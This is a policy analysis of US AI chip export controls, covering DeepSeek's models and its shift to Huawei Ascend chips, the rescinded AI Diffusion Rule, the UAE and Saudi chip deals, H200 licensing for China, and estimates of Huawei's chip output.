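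Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the controls could still have held it back. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Two years later he told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to minutes leaked to the press. He is not neutral, because he would benefit from looser controls, but he made the second statement to people whose money he wanted and who had reason to worry about a chip shortage. His 20,000 H-series equivalents are also little more than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

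### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1's release. His reply starts from the claim that training a model of any given quality gets about four times cheaper each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of a year before V3, for what he describes as a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, an equally good model would be three or four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and thought this accounted for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost.

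This calculation depends on the fourfold rate, which Amodei calls a guess. His team's estimate in 2020 was only 1.68-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements in methods contributed about 2.3-fold a year, while the compute needed for one modest score fell about sevenfold a year. At the lower of these rates, V3 was somewhat cheaper than the trend predicted, and at the higher rate it was more expensive. Amodei also left aside reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, which, if true, would make it harder to credit the savings to its engineering. He was probably right that V3 was no break with the past, but the evidence is not precise enough to show that it was "on trend".

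Amodei also argued that when a given result becomes cheaper, companies spend as much as before or more and train a better model. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far more chips. OpenAI's compute kept growing rapidly, which supports his argument and suggests that investors had misjudged how efficiency would affect demand. Amodei expected that AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but were unlikely to hide $100 billion, so the controls could determine whether China had such systems at all.

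Whether efficiency undermines the controls depends on their purpose. If the aim is to delay a government from getting a model good enough for a particular military task, the controls become less effective every year because the task requires fewer chips. If the aim is to keep the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones, efficiency helps whoever has more chips. DeepSeek's success is bad news for the first aim but little evidence against the second.

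V3 was also a poor test of how developers cope with scarce computing power, because the H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. It showed what a skilled team could do with 2,048 fast chips when that was still enough to train a near-frontier model. Amodei pointed out that the controls were never meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

### Training and serving under the controls

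After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller attributes this to a lack of chips for serving customers. That is an inference, since running the world's most popular app might overwhelm any small company. But DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that R1 brought in $562,027 a day at a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A company with such margins would normally add capacity quickly, so the restriction fits Liang's complaint that he was short of chips, not money.

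Miller's article, published in July 2025, judges the controls separately in three areas:

- Chipmaking: a large effect. Without American pressure on the Netherlands, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019. Miller thinks it would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.
- Models: little effect. Chinese models scored close to American ones on standard tests, although the controls may have made it harder to offer them to many users.
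- Infrastructure abroad: a large effect. Miller found a single announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips outside China, 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

This is more useful than a single verdict on the controls, but Miller's standard is inconsistent. He compares Chinese chipmaking with what it would have been without the controls, but he compares Chinese models only with American ones, so he doesn't show how good they would have been with more chips. The two successes he cites also owe more to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment than to those on AI chips. Huawei had few chips to sell abroad because SMIC could not make enough of them.

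Miller also cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. If so, DeepSeek was short of chips partly because of how China distributed them, which the US government does not control.

### Why a developer short of chips gives its models away

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed and sell access. Selling access requires enough chips to serve every customer, while users can run an open-weight model on their own chips or a cloud company's. A developer with too few chips to serve all its customers therefore loses less by letting them run the model themselves. It also gains users abroad and benefits from improvements that outsiders make. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, regards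 Chinese developers' release of open-weight models as partly a by-product of the export controls, and Egypt Independent links it to shortages of chips and capital.

In 2024 Liang described open source as more a matter of culture than of commerce. He said that it earned respect and attracted talent, and argued that keeping methods secret gives only a temporary advantage. This explanation has little to do with chips. DeepSeek loses revenue from businesses that run its models on their own machines, but earns money from those that pay to use its API. A developer need not be short of chips to release its models openly, since Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of chips when it released its Llama models.

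In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks, the copies that users make of a project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They used unrelated projects as a comparison group. After these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

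The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and the study's design weakens it as evidence. Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the hour of the day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, which GitHub uses, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's working day and the American morning. The baseline week before the October 2022 rule coincided with China's National Day holiday, and DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule. The comparison with unrelated projects may correct for the holiday but not for the V3 release.

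They also found that China's output of papers on efficient training and deployment grew relative to America's after 2022. But they counted papers rather than each country's share of AI research on these topics, so the general growth of Chinese publishing could explain some of the increase. Forks show who uses open models, not why companies release them, and China's five-year plan had promoted open source since 2021. The study is compatible with Ball's view but doesn't test it directly.

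The practice of releasing open models may not last. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Chinese developers reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open.

### V4 and the move to Huawei

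DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about three times as much training arithmetic as V3. Many of the improvements make the model more efficient to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4 needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The paper also estimates that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning. In July, Liang put the company 12 to 18 months behind the leading American developers.

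The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that a DeepSeek model coming out first on Huawei would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He was concerned that developers who write software for Huawei's chips no longer depend on Nvidia's. This version of the argument that export controls backfire does not assume that scarcity makes developers more efficient. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument.

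According to the leaked minutes, Liang described the purchases to investors chiefly as support for a domestic hardware industry. He said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, but larger Chinese companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". His remarks suggest that necessity was not the main reason for the purchases. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek was still getting around the controls while it helped build an alternative to American chips.

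It has also given up its policy of refusing outside money. A first round in May 2026 raised 50 billion yuan and valued the company at about $52 billion. Liang suspended a second round in July after the minutes leaked, but DeepSeek completed it in October, raising nearly $16 billion from investors including state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Liang plans to spend some of the company's money on its own large computing clusters.

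In September DeepSeek and Huawei released programming tools for Ascend chips and a system that links 128 of them, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its own users on Ascend chips, so other companies can now do the same. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips, which have so far mostly run finished DeepSeek models. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

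## The AI Diffusion Rule and the countries that depend on American chips

BIS aimed its 2022 and 2023 rules mainly at China. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it tried to control where in the world companies could build large amounts of AI compute. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country, then exempted or capped most of the trade. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and instead bargained with individual governments, including those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both countries have the money and energy for huge data centres but need American permission to equip them with advanced chips.

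### Three groups of countries

The text of the rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts destinations into three groups:

- Allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could import any number of chips without a licence after certifying that they would not pass them on.
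- Embargoed countries: Country Group D:5 and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- Everyone else: BIS would presume approval up to a national cap and deny applications beyond it.

Location alone did not give a company free access. An Indian company's data centre in Germany, for example, still needed a licence.

The rule capped licensed deliveries to each country in the middle group at a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, or about 14,000 of the newer B300s. Buyers could also import a smaller quantity each year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this exemption covered the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals.

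| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved operator in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Fifty thousand H100s are 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, so the cap left room for a developer near the frontier in 2024. But they are about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, so a middle-group country that wanted to keep up would soon have needed the route in the last row of the table.

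### What approved operators had to accept

That route was for data-centre operators that BIS had vetted and called validated end users. A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status and build in most of the world. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Their allowance rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

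The security conditions required operators to pass a yearly outside audit against US government standards for sensitive cloud systems, vet their staff, and keep windows out of the server areas. Operators also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response. Twice a year they had to report how many chips they had at each site. They had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

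Another condition mattered more for who could reach the frontier. Without separate permission from BIS, an approved operator could not train one of the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country, or rent out chips for such training to a company based there. The operator could fine-tune an existing model, using up to 25% of the original training computation, and serve users freely. A middle-group country could therefore host American models on hundreds of thousands of chips.

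The rule also controlled model weights, the trained parameters of a model. BIS required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and presumed denial for recipients based outside the allied group. A new foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model, because there was little point in restricting a capability that anyone could download. This threshold would have risen with each release of a stronger open model.

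The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" while "keeping frontier training at home". The limits served both aims and gave Washington something to trade. A country could raise its limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000 by aligning its export controls and its energy and technology security policies with America's, and it could get well beyond that if its companies accepted the operators' conditions.

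### Objections and repeal

American allies and technology companies argued that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Nvidia opposed the rule. Some AI companies, however, publicly supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

Governments in the middle group objected to being ranked below the 18 allies, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* lists Iceland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe among the friendly countries left out. When BIS abandoned the rule, it cited harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, as O'Melveny reported.

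In 2025, the diplomatic objection to the rule was stronger than the competitive one. Israel and Poland had an immediate grievance, because they would have had to negotiate for the access to chips that Spain received automatically. Caps hurt American competitiveness most when buyers can turn to another supplier, and Huawei then had very few chips to sell abroad. The competitive objection becomes stronger as Chinese production grows.

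On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Pillsbury reported that in May 2026 the GAO decided the non-enforcement order was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access.

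Abandoning the rule helped the Gulf less than it helped Iceland. Most Middle Eastern countries already needed licences for advanced chips under the 2023 controls, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS left those controls in place. Gulf buyers now had neither a published cap nor a published allowance, so the number of chips they got and the terms depended on negotiation.

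### The Gulf chip agreements

Both Gulf agreements date from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE and the United States announced a campus near Abu Dhabi for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati technology group G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, which planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and buy several hundred thousand over five years.

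Approval took another six months. In November 2025 Washington cleared up to 35,000 Blackwell-generation GB300s for each country, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Humain announced its first Nvidia shipment before the end of the year. The UAE's ambassador announced "the first batch" for his country on 8 May 2026, a year after the original agreement. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that the approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint oversight.

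If each GB300 has the same TPP as a B300, 35,000 of them total about 1.96 billion TPP, two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's national cap. But by the spring of 2026, the rule would have allowed a single approved operator 2.69 billion TPP. The first Gulf approvals were therefore no larger than what a company could have received under the abandoned rule if it met the conditions.

The UAE's terms became much more generous in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and named companies receive advanced chips without a licence, but other buyers in the country still need one. The named companies are G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or apply for approval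 again. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its data-centre investment with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also said it would favourably review applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded testimony from the commerce secretary. The payment does not prove improper influence, but such suspicions are harder to answer when officials negotiate country by country than when they apply one published cap.

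### Hosts or frontier developers?

So far both countries are mainly hosts, customers and investors. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia plans by up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon plans to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and Humain and xAI plan a joint site of more than 500 megawatts. IT-Online's *Saudi’s Humain ploughs $3bn into xAI* (2026) reported that Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI, a stake that became SpaceX shares.

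Humain has its own language model, ALLaM, which underlies an Arabic chatbot. In the UAE, the state oil company ADNOC uses a 70-billion-parameter model in its operations, but in November 2026 it turned to OpenAI's platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both models are useful to a region or an industry, but neither puts its country at the frontier.

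The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, scored the UAE 17.3 out of 25, just below the level of a "frontier AI power", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The score counts infrastructure, investment and the use of AI, so a country can score well without training a leading model.

The approved chips would not have been enough anyway. By TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 124,000 H100s. That is a fifth of Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier developers. Deliveries are harder to establish than approvals. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems in service by September 2026 and expected about 6,000 more Nvidia chips in the last quarter of the year.

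Data centres in the UAE also face a risk of attack, which export licences cannot address. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and Iran's military later named Stargate as a target in a video. The UAE is now reworking the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Dispersed sites are better suited to running AI models for users than to training them. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate were due in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

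### Promoting American AI abroad

While it negotiated with the Gulf, the Trump administration also set up the American AI Exports Program to sell American AI more widely. The programme follows from an executive order of July 2025 and aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Each proposal must come from a group of companies led by an American one and cover chips, data, models, security and applications, although customers may buy only some of these. Foreign firms may take part, and hardware needs only 51% American content, as CyberScoop reported. The Commerce Department accepted proposals from April to June 2026. The administration has also announced financing for buyers, including a World Bank fund.

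Both this programme and the Diffusion Rule were meant to keep other countries on American technology. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the supply of chips and offered more to countries that accepted more conditions. The exports programme promotes sales, on the view that any sale American companies miss is an opportunity for Chinese ones. But a government's threat to withhold chips becomes less believable the more openly it pursues sales.

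### Chip access as the price of a safety regime

Washington has used chip access to obtain security commitments, investment and diplomatic support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using chip access to make AI development safer. Countries would first regulate frontier training at home. Developers would notify their government before a large training run and submit a risk assessment, and they might eventually need approval for the run. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor these national regimes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

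Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose even better than nuclear materials. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Enforcement would begin with a registry of individually numbered chips, followed by random audits and security features on the chips.

The Gulf agreements support part of this argument. The UAE accepted joint oversight, promised large investments and agreed to terms under which its leading AI companies may become American. A government that accepts such terms to get chips would probably also agree to notify an international agency of large training runs. The Diffusion Rule shows that officials can write detailed conditions for chip exports, although its conditions dealt with theft, diversion and misuse and did not require host countries to regulate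 dangerous training.

But the United States can demand only so much in return for its chips, and it has used its leverage for other things. A safety regime would have to compete for priority with investment, military cooperation and sales for American companies. It would also have to survive changes of government, and the Diffusion Rule lasted less than four months.

The leverage is weakest over the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable developers. The United States needs nobody's permission to use American chips, and it could hardly demand regulation abroad that it did not impose at home. China has little reason to join a safety regime if the United States would still withhold the best chips. Offering to sell China those chips in return for joining might persuade it, but would sacrifice the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

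Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and acknowledges that the case for them weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for compute. Once Huawei can export chips in large numbers, a country that dislikes the terms can buy from it instead, so the bargaining power is greatest now, before any such agreement exists.

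## H200 sales to China and the supply of Chinese-made chips

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. It allowed them again in July, and in December it decided to allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing speed. BIS had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but hardly any had arrived. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology and slow Huawei. Opponents argue that the sales give China chips it cannot make. Much of the dispute depends on how many AI chips Chinese factories can produce.

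### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 fell below the 2023 thresholds, so in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that the chip would now need a licence. It wanted to address the risk that the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement also covered AMD's similar MI308 chip and was to last indefinitely.

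Three months later, officials promised to grant the licences. Throughout the spring they had insisted that the H20 was not part of the trade talks with China, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called it "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China after US export nod*). The United States wanted China to export more rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. The risk of a Chinese supercomputer was the same in July as in April, so either officials had never thought it very serious or they decided that the minerals mattered more.

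John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese companies could produce. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did have only 80% of the H20's memory bandwidth, but it had about five times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Moolenaar proposed limiting exports to chips just better than those China can make at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Such a limit would keep American companies competitive without giving China much better chips. But it would not cap the number of chips sold, and China has too few chips as well as less advanced ones.

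President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow H200 sales to China, with a 25% fee going to the US government. AMD and Intel could sell similar chips. The Congressional Research Service had already raised legal doubts about the government taking a share of licensed sales. It notes that, in addition to the Constitution's ban on export taxes, federal law bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences.

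The rule that BIS (2026) published in January allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is 15,832, while that of Nvidia's B300 is about 56,000, far above the limit. BIS added the memory bandwidth limit, which the 2023 thresholds did not include, but set it high enough for both the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

BIS cannot approve a sale to a military user, and the rule has conditions meant to stop certain other users from accessing the chips remotely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China* (2026). Sellers must also show that American customers will not face shortages. Moolenaar (2026) doubted that they could, noting that Nvidia had about 700,000 chips available and that making more would require memory that was already scarce worldwide. A week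 later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill restricting such exports. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

Companies applied to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, published the licence data on 19 November 2026, using a power that the 2018 Act gives him.

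Those four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, McGuire, who used to work on these controls in government, called this "astonishing", and the Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make a company a military user under export law, so the rule's ban on military users excludes fewer buyers than it seems to.

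BIS was stricter about Chinese data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without a decision, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

Deliveries were a small fraction of the approvals. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in late February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them, but none had received any. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping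 H200s to China. Nobody has published the exact number delivered.

Beijing may be part of the reason, because it had already refused some American chips, including the H20. McGuire thought this refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, since Chinese companies were so short of computing power that even H20s would have helped. The Congressional Research Service describes a longer-standing Chinese policy of seeking self-reliance and restricting foreign companies' access to the Chinese market as domestic companies catch up.

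If Beijing only wanted better chips, it should have welcomed the H200. The low deliveries in 2026 therefore count against McGuire's explanation, but only if Beijing caused them. The American conditions could also have held up sales, as Nvidia said its licences had "strict conditions and limited volumes". The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies, at least, wanted to buy.

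### The argument over sales

Trump said that selling H200s would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales to China*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was the leading advocate for sales within the administration. He said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". The argument is that Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will buy less from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money for research and fewer customers helping it improve its products.

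Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (2025) quotes Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, who called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion", saying China will build its own industry regardless of what it can buy. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military also quoted in the article, expected the decision to allow the sales to have a limited effect because Beijing does not want to rely on Nvidia in the long run.

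McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. Divided among four Chinese AI developers, the chips would let each build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025. BIS approved less than a third of that number, and hardly any of the approved chips arrived.

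The H200 went on sale in 2024, but it is not obsolete. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation, and that developers train frontier models on a generation of chips for roughly four years. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) argues that even small sales help China's AI industry and its military. Any useful chip would help them, but a few thousand H200s would make little difference to a country that already has the equivalent of millions of H100s.

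The White House had reasons to think Huawei was a serious rival. According to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025), officials concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. This is plausible on paper, since the Huawei system has the higher peak speed, equal to about 295 H100s, compared with about 180 for 72 B200s.

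But the comparison is between single systems, and each Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. McGuire expected Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, even on his most generous assumptions, while Nvidia built almost 300,000 racks. The same press report cited an expectation that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 430,000, or 1.5 million counting all Ascend chips.

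### Why Chinese factories make so few AI chips

An AI chip contains one or more processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Export controls make both harder for China to produce.

American and allied restrictions keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so SMIC prints its finest circuits with older deep ultraviolet machines. It gets smaller features by splitting a pattern into several exposures, but each extra exposure adds time, expense and a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 and thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

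Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because their dies are so large. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any falls exponentially with area:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints them. Huawei gave up some speed in exchange, so the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C.

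McGuire took the lower speed as a sign that SMIC was struggling and as a sign that TSMC might have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC made nearly three million of these dies for a Huawei shell company. That is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make without TSMC.

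SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. It also noted that Huawei is building its own factories, some of which the export controls do not cover. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because SMIC can probably make large numbers of processor dies if Huawei keeps them small.

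Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory. By August 2026 it was making trial quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, but hardly any of the stacks worked, according to Notebookcheck. South Korean manufacturers were about two generations ahead.

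### From memory stacks to finished chips

Memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production, so analysts can estimate its output from its memory supply. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory. If each stockpiled stack holds 16 gigabytes, one chip needs eight stacks, and 10 million stacks are enough for 1.25 million chips. This is within Epoch AI's range of one to two million.

Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the rest, together with memory smuggled that year, will be enough for 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. The 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. It is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and is better at generating the answer.

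The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 8,000 and it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, based on ChinaTalk's figures.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
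| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. A year earlier, McGuire forecast under 3% in his main case and about 4% in his most generous one.

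The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but they are not independent, because both draw on SemiAnalysis for China's memory supply or its effects. Half of the chips in the table are 950PRs, and that number comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. H100-equivalents also don't account for software, which probably makes Huawei's real position worse, or for memory bandwidth, on which its chips compare better.

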